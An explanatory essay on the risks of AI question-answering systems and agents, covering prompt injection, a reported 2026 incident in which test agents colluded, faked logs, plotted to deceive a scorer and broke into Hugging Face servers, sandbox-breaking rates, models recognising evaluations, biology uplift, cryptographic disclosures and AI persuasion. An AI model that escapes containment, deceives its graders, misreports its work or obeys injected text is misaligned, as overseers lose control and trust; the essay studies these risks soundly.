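In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online to answer moral questions. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues describe training it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. Human checkers accepted 92.1% of its answers on a test set, but members of the public soon found they could get it to approve of terrible acts by adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy". The score measured agreement with ordinary judgements, so it was weak evidence of how the model would handle questions designed to mislead it.

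Later language models write much more persuasive answers. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

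The study is good evidence that people would accept a machine's moral advice, but weak evidence that the advice is better, because it had no independent standard of correctness. Readers may have responded to a thorough or sympathetic style, and sycophancy can make a reply more popular without making it more accurate. Readers may also underrate a column that tells them something unwelcome.

Checking whether a model's answers are consistent is a partial test of them that doesn't depend on their popularity. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people the same dilemmas in different wordings. The models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was about doing nothing instead of acting. People showed no such bias. Raters usually read a single reply,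 so they can't notice this fault when the reply is well written.

Models have changed a great deal since then, but users can easily repeat the test. They can ask in one conversation whether it is wrong to eat pigs, and in another whether it is acceptable. A model that answers "no" both times has contradicted itself. They can then ask about dogs and, if the answer differs, check whether the model gives a reason and applies it to other animals too. Failing these tests is a good reason to distrust the model's advice, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the advice is right, since a model that always approves of eating animals and one that always condemns it can both be consistent.

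## Letting the answering system carry out tasks

A school that asks an oracle for a lunch menu can reject the answer. If the system also orders the food, it can order for a bad menu before anyone has read it. Being able to act also gives the system new ways to raise its score and gives strangers a way to make it do things its user never asked for.

### From better answers to more resources

Suppose a system's only goal is to give accurate answers. More computing power would make many of its answers more accurate. If the system estimates a death rate by simulating patients at random, its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so each halving of the error takes four times as much computing. Additional computing helps less and less, but it never stops helping. More information also helps, including information the system doesn't have permission to read.

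A system can also raise its score by making the world more predictable. Suppose a chemist asks whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and the odds are even. Under the quadratic scoring rule, an honest forecast of 50% scores 0.75. A system that can also cancel the order can forecast 0%, cancel it and score 1. The forecasts of bank runs could come true only if people heard them and reacted, but the system can make this forecast come true even if nobody reads it.

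Bengio calls such aims instrumental goals. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, knows more and controls more of its surroundings, so nobody has to put these aims into it deliberately. A pure oracle with the same goal would have the same incentives, but it could act on them only by persuading a reader.

The argument assumes that the system chooses actions for their effect on its score. A predictor trained only on fixed records was never rewarded for cancelling an order, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to try. Today's agents meet the assumption at least in part, because developers train them by trial and error to complete tasks. Even a system that chooses this way would benefit from cancelling an order only if the gain outweighed any penalty, so training that reliably punished unauthorised cancellations would make cancelling a bad way to score. The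 argument identifies which actions would be useful to such a system, but people have to observe real systems to find out how often they take those actions.

### Text that works as a command

The chemist now asks an agent to compare three suppliers and order a compound from the cheapest. One supplier's web page contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to email the customer's past orders to a certain address. If the agent sends the email, the attack has succeeded. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material a model was only supposed to read.

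The attack is possible because a language model receives its user's request and the web page as one stream of text. Developers can train it to give the request priority, but no fixed barrier separates the two. If an oracle reads the page, at worst it gives a bad answer, such as recommending the wrong supplier, which the chemist might notice. An agent can send the email before the chemist sees anything. The theft requires access to private records, exposure to a stranger's text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents this particular theft, but an agent that does errands usually has all three.

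Anthropic measured the risk for an agent that operates a web browser. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), it reported that deliberate attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% of the time with them. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025), it gave a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on a different test in which the attacker could adapt. These figures are a year old or more, and they apply only to pages that contain an attack. But even 1% adds up. If an agent opens 100 malicious pages and each attack has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

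1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

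To measure how well its models could attack software, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was told to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, using only a specified weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

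Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages where others could read them. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But some had also got onto the internet, read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to deceive the scorer.

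The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. They ran programs on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. None of this improved their scores. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

The agents' written reasoning fits the argument about resources fairly well. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system classified 97 as mentioning getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as showing a broader interest in shared equipment or credentials. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

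Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they show that an agent's own log can be an unreliable way to check its work.

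Agents also treated messages from other agents as commands. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't cover harm to real systems. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the work, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, although in this case no outside attacker had planted the message.

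People were far behind the agents throughout. The agents first got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover their activity came on July 19. By then Hugging Face had cut off their access. The agents produced 70,000 messages in five days, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 24 working days to read them. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was.

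### Competing explanations

OpenAI says four patterns in the models' behaviour contributed. Agents cheated to get higher scores, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and took on goals from one another. The company also admits that it had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products. Its systems for monitoring written reasoning were not running on these tests. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls from ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems.

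Bengio wrote in September 2026 that these incidents result from how developers train the models. Training by imitation and then by trial and error produces a system that searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, and larger models trained for longer are better at this search. He therefore expects such incidents to become more severe unless developers change their methods.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, rejects this kind of account in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She says OpenAI neglected basic engineering that would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of models with intentions conveniently lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

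Khlaaf and Bengio are partly answering different questions. Khlaaf addresses why nothing stopped the agents, while Bengio addresses why they tried. OpenAI's findings about its missing safeguards support Khlaaf's explanation. The evidence for Bengio's comes from a training run that contributed to the main model involved. During that run, OpenAI found rising rates of unauthorised communication and of attempts to probe the surrounding systems, and training rewarded some of this behaviour. A stronger barrier would have contained the agents, but it would not have changed what they had learned to do.

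Similar behaviour elsewhere also makes it hard to blame one company's engineering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a security test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. According to AISI, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) mentions another incident, in which agents took sustained action against real people during a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

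*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that very complex systems produce accidents even when managed flawlessly. It compares the attack with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988, and recommends building organisations that can respond quickly. The recommendation is sensible, but Perrow's idea fits this case poorly because OpenAI's management was far from flawless. The security researcher Joshua Saxe told Scientific American that companies had run tests like this for years, and that what had changed was the models' capability.

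None of these explanations easily accounts for the agents' generosity. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Bengio argues that cooperation follows when agents have overlapping goals, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have left the risk to somebody else. OpenAI suspects that the models had learned to cooperate while training to work in teams, and then did so where they weren't supposed to. That seems more plausible to me than the agents calculating that cooperation would serve their own goals.

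The outside investigation can't settle the matter because it did not cover the models' training. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that its analysis had misled them.

### What tests of newer models measure

Developers have since tested whether newer models stay within their limits. Anthropic placed models in a sandbox, an isolated workspace, with deliberate gaps that a model could exploit. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

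| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

OpenAI reported more mixed results in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. For someone who wants true answers, the omissions may matter more than the drop in improper actions. If an agent can't open one of three trial reports and summarises the other two without saying so, its conclusion can be wrong even if it describes those two accurately.

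A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which makes the sandbox result much harder to interpret. If the same percentage applied there, then out of 1,000 scenarios, the model would break the limits in 31, and in 40 it would not consider that it might be in a test. All or none of the 31 violations could fall among those 40, so the violation rate when the model doesn't suspect a test could be anywhere from zero to about 78%.

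That range is a worst case. The two figures come from different tests, and a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and their beliefs about its scorer drove them to attack. Still, the fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or some of each, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

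Researchers could compare scenarios in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models are likely to be better at hiding this awareness. Incidents in ordinary use are therefore valuable evidence, although they show up only after something has gone wrong.

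METR was similarly cautious about Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In its October 2026 review of that section of Anthropic's risk report, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because their training or Anthropic's safeguards were good enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Limited ability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve, so Anthropic's low risk rating for Mythos 5.2 in November needs separate evidence.

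### Keeping answers and actions apart

A user who needs both answers and actions can still separate them. The simplest way is to have the system write a plan and wait for a person to approve it. The chemist would see the agent's choice of supplier, the price and the address before the agent spent any money.

Reviewing forty plans a day at six minutes each takes four hours, and a tired reviewer may start approving plans without reading them. A manager can detect this from the approval times in the log. An 800-word plan takes over three minutes to read at ordinary speed, so an approval after five seconds means that nobody read it. The manager can also slip in plans with known faults. If the reviewer approves 9 out of 20 of these, real faulty plans are probably being approved at a similar rate.

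An approved plan also doesn't cover text the agent reads later. If a web page contains an instruction to send an email that wasn't in the plan, the software has to stop and ask again, and it must not treat silence as approval. In July one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

Another way is to use separate components for predicting and acting, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes with the Scientist AI guardrail. A similar division helps against prompt injection. One component reads the suppliers' pages and can return only a price and a delivery date. The other places the order without seeing the pages, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it, though a supplier can still list a false price.

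This arrangement needs more computation and is less flexible, because the reader can't pass on a useful warning that doesn't fit the form. The components may also share faults, especially if both use the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was deceptive. So a checker that almost never objects may be a bad sign. Users can test the checker with actions they know are harmful, and compare its predictions with what happens after the actions it allows.

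Permissions can also be limited to the task. The chemist's agent might be allowed to read three suppliers' sites and place one order of up to $500, with permissions that expire that evening. Even if a malicious page took complete control of the agent, it could waste no more than $500. This protection doesn't depend on an attentive reviewer or an honest model, so it makes sense to set it up first and save human approval for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

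Somebody has to work out in advance what each task needs, and limits that are too narrow will block useful work. The software that enforces the limits can also fail. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet, but they found flaws in a service they were allowed to use. Warning signs include repeated requests for things the task doesn't require, and credentials that still work after the task is over. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

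Agents also need a good way to stop when they can't complete a task. If training gives no reward for giving up and no penalty for trying again, it favours endless attempts, just as a test with no penalty for wrong answers favours guessing. OpenAI is expanding its use of training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. When a limit blocks the chemist's order, the agent should report which permission it lacked so that the chemist can decide whether to grant it.

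## Deciding who may ask and how far to rely on the answers

The limits on the chemist's agent restrict only what the agent does, so they don't help when the answer itself is dangerous. Someone who reads how to make a toxin or break a code can do the harm themselves. Even an oracle that only answers questions therefore needs rules about who may ask which questions. Its users also have to decide how much to believe, because a convincing mistake can also do damage.

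### Whether answers help novices with dangerous biology

Developers worry that an oracle could help people with no scientific training make a biological weapon. In the best test so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks in a real laboratory with language models or with only the internet. The tasks stood in for the steps of producing a virus from genetic material.

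Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, such as growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a huge benefit unlikely, but they are consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

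AI helped much more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology questions they could answer at a computer. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, and about 90% of them reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. AI probably helped less in the laboratory because laboratory work takes practice as well as information. Both studies used models that are well out of date, so the laboratory result is only weak reassurance about the systems of December 2026.

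Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. If ten requests in a million are malicious, classifiers this good would stop nine or ten of them and refuse about 3,800 innocent ones.

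Many of the people turned away would be biologists, because their questions look most like an attacker's. Developers can exempt researchers from these refusals after checking their identity and work. Such vetting is sensible for the most dangerous subjects, but it favours scientists at well-known institutions, and a vetted person can still misuse an answer or lose a password.

### A mathematical answer that breaks codes

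On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers by unreleased Claude models on lattices, the mathematics behind the main US standards for encryption that quantum computers shouldn't be able to break. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions.

A typical lattice problem hides a secret in slightly wrong sums. Suppose the secret is the pair 3 and 5. Its owner publishes multipliers, say 2 and 7, and calculates 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41. The owner then divides by 17, keeps only the remainder, 7, and adds a small error to get 8. Anyone could find the pair from two exact sums using school algebra, but no known method is fast enough when there are hundreds of secret numbers and an error in every sum. In a structured lattice, the multipliers follow a repeating pattern, which makes the system more efficient but gives an attacker something to exploit.

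One of the papers describes a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, gives its running time as

*n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>,

where *n* is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays fixed. To see how slowly this grows, take the simplest case, *n*<sup>log₂ *n*</sup>. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the cost from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup> steps, while a cost of 2<sup>*n*</sup> would rise from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>.

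The real attack needs far more computation than this simple case suggests. CIRG found that it would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks while *n* stays at 256, so the slow growth in *n* doesn't directly make the attack a threat.

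The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the other three papers strengthened confidence in a slower alternative, which uses unstructured lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

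### Why officials wanted a faster switch

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA (the US codebreaking agency) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Many people assumed the announcement referred to the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a British official corrected this the next day, saying the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms.

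Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later, according to an NSA warning quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Officials therefore want organisations to switch encryption before anyone can use the attack. Suppose a medical record must stay private for ten years, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in seven. A copy they steal today will still be sensitive for three years after they can read it. Switching next year will not protect that copy, but it will protect records people send after the switch.

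Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and decided not to publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

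### Publishing, delaying or withholding

AI companies have handled such discoveries in several ways. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The attacks affected no system in use, so publishing them let other researchers check the work at little risk. Anthropic gave drafts of the lattice results to the government and outside cryptographers on November 16 and published two weeks later. The delay gave experts time to prepare an assessment but did not prevent a weekend of rumours.

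Google tried something between publishing and withholding. *The Proof They Couldn't Publish* describes how, in spring 2026, the company announced a method that would let a quantum computer break 256-bit elliptic curves with fewer resources. These curves protect much of today's internet traffic. Google released a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that the method exists without revealing it. But knowing that a better method exists encourages others to look for it. EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization* reports that outsiders later found the hidden improvement, and that amateurs were using AI systems to search for more improvements and a program to test each attempt.

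The NSA's new guidance also gave clues about the unpublished weaknesses. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared it with the agency's usual advice and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objected that the officials named no affected algorithm while experts who knew more stayed silent. He feared that frightened organisations would rush their upgrades and break important systems.

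Withholding an answer works only until somebody else finds it. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, so it would be unwise to assume that will take long. For a flaw in a system people use, it seems best to tell those who can repair it, set a date for publishing the method, and name the affected algorithm early. Naming the algorithm tells attackers where to look, but Valsorda's inference suggests that serious attackers could already guess, while ordinary administrators were left unsure what to replace.

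The government may want more control than this. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes proposals to require security clearances for such research and give the NSA a "first look" at important findings. According to the sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused this research at the agency's request. The NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). A pause would make American companies' methods less likely to leak, but it would also stop those companies from finding weaknesses for defenders to fix, while researchers elsewhere could continue.

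### Answers that change people's minds

Most harmful answers will be far more ordinary than a codebreaking method. Anyone who controls an oracle can also order it to persuade its readers. In early role-play tests, a person playing a confined AI sometimes persuaded the person playing its gatekeeper to let it out.

Much larger experiments now measure ordinary persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. The conversations moved people's opinions by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 16 points when the researchers combined the most persuasive methods. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring the arguments to each person helped much less.

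The most persuasive tactic was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but many of the claims were wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across the experiments, methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. This doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones, because a model told to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones.

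In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested conversations with AI models about real elections. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

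A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), measured actions as well as opinions. In experiments with 14,779 people, conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by up to about 20 percentage points. How much a model changed people's opinions didn't predict how much it changed their actions, so the opinion studies are a poor guide to how people will vote. The participants had also agreed to these conversations, whereas a political campaign has to get voters' attention first.

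AI can also leave people better informed. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), a study of 2,858 people in Britain, found that participants learned about as much from models as from their own searches. The effect on users depends largely on whether the model is set up to inform or persuade, and they often can't tell which. Someone who suddenly feels convinced should check two or three of the claims that mattered most, and ask a different model for the best case against the conclusion. These checks matter more when an answer contains many facts, because a false one is harder to notice.

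### Why people stop checking

Accurate answers create a different problem, because people gradually stop checking them and may lose the skill to do so. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this loss of skill in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

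The most obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to depend on the marks. But the study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors were very experienced, so the study may understate the effect on people who learn the job with AI from the start.

Something similar happened in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned AI help to nearly a thousand Turkish students practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm.

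Even skilled people follow a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

Rare errors are also easier to overlook. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for objects in images resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers could similarly miss a larger share of an oracle's mistakes as it becomes more accurate and its mistakes become rarer.

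Suppose a hospital uses 10,000 answers a year from an oracle that is wrong once in 1,000 answers. A reviewer checks one answer in fifty, chosen at random, and always recognises a mistake. Each of the ten wrong answers has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that they all escape is about

0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 82%.

If the reviewer misses 30% of the mistakes in the sample, as in the baggage experiment, the chance that all ten wrong answers get through rises to about 87%, so in most years the hospital would be using all ten and its inspections would have found none of them.

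Finding no mistakes in the sample would not even show that errors are this rare. If the oracle were wrong 1.5% of the time, it would make 150 mistakes a year, and a sample of 200 answers would still contain none of them about one year in 20. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the original ten mistakes, a perfect reviewer would have to check about 2,600 answers instead of 200.

The hospital would do better to choose most of its checks by how much harm a mistake would do. If 200 of the answers concern unusual doses of dangerous drugs, the reviewer can check them all with the same effort. The hospital should also check a few other answers at random, since some harmful mistakes will be in answers that nobody thought risky. When a case matters, reviewers should write down their own answer before seeing the oracle's. Doctors should also regularly do some examinations without AI. This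 takes time, and doctors may miss a few growths that the AI would have marked, but it lets the hospital notice when people's skills are slipping.

### Who owns the oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that the first owner of an oracle much better than any other would gain great power. They could ask which shares to buy, how to win an election or how to design a weapon, and have people carry out the advice. They could also ask how to build a better oracle, and so extend the lead.

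So far, competition has kept any owner from holding such a lead for long. Several companies sell systems of broadly similar ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses separately. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, and foreign researchers keep working, a pause of nearly two months uses up about two-thirds of the American lead in cryptography.

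Selling answers also helps competitors catch up, because they can train their own models on those answers, a process called distillation. The NSA and two other US agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. An owner could prevent this by keeping its best model private, but would then give up the revenue from selling that model's answers.

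A ninety-day lead is short in the chatbot market, but it can matter a great deal when one answer is enough. Someone who could secretly read encrypted messages for that long might learn things that stay valuable for years. The models that found the recent weaknesses were unreleased, so most people could not have asked them the same questions. A "first look" would give an early advantage to the NSA, which both protects American communications and reads foreign ones.

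Models that anyone can download weaken the owner's power further, since their makers can't cut off a user or raise the price. They also make restrictions on dangerous questions much harder to enforce. People who run a model on their own computers can remove its trained refusals, and no company screens their questions. Withholding the best models only delays the spread of dangerous abilities. CyberScoop reported that the cybersecurity agencies of the US and four allied countries expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year despite the companies' restrictions. The delay is still useful if people spend it repairing the systems those abilities would threaten.
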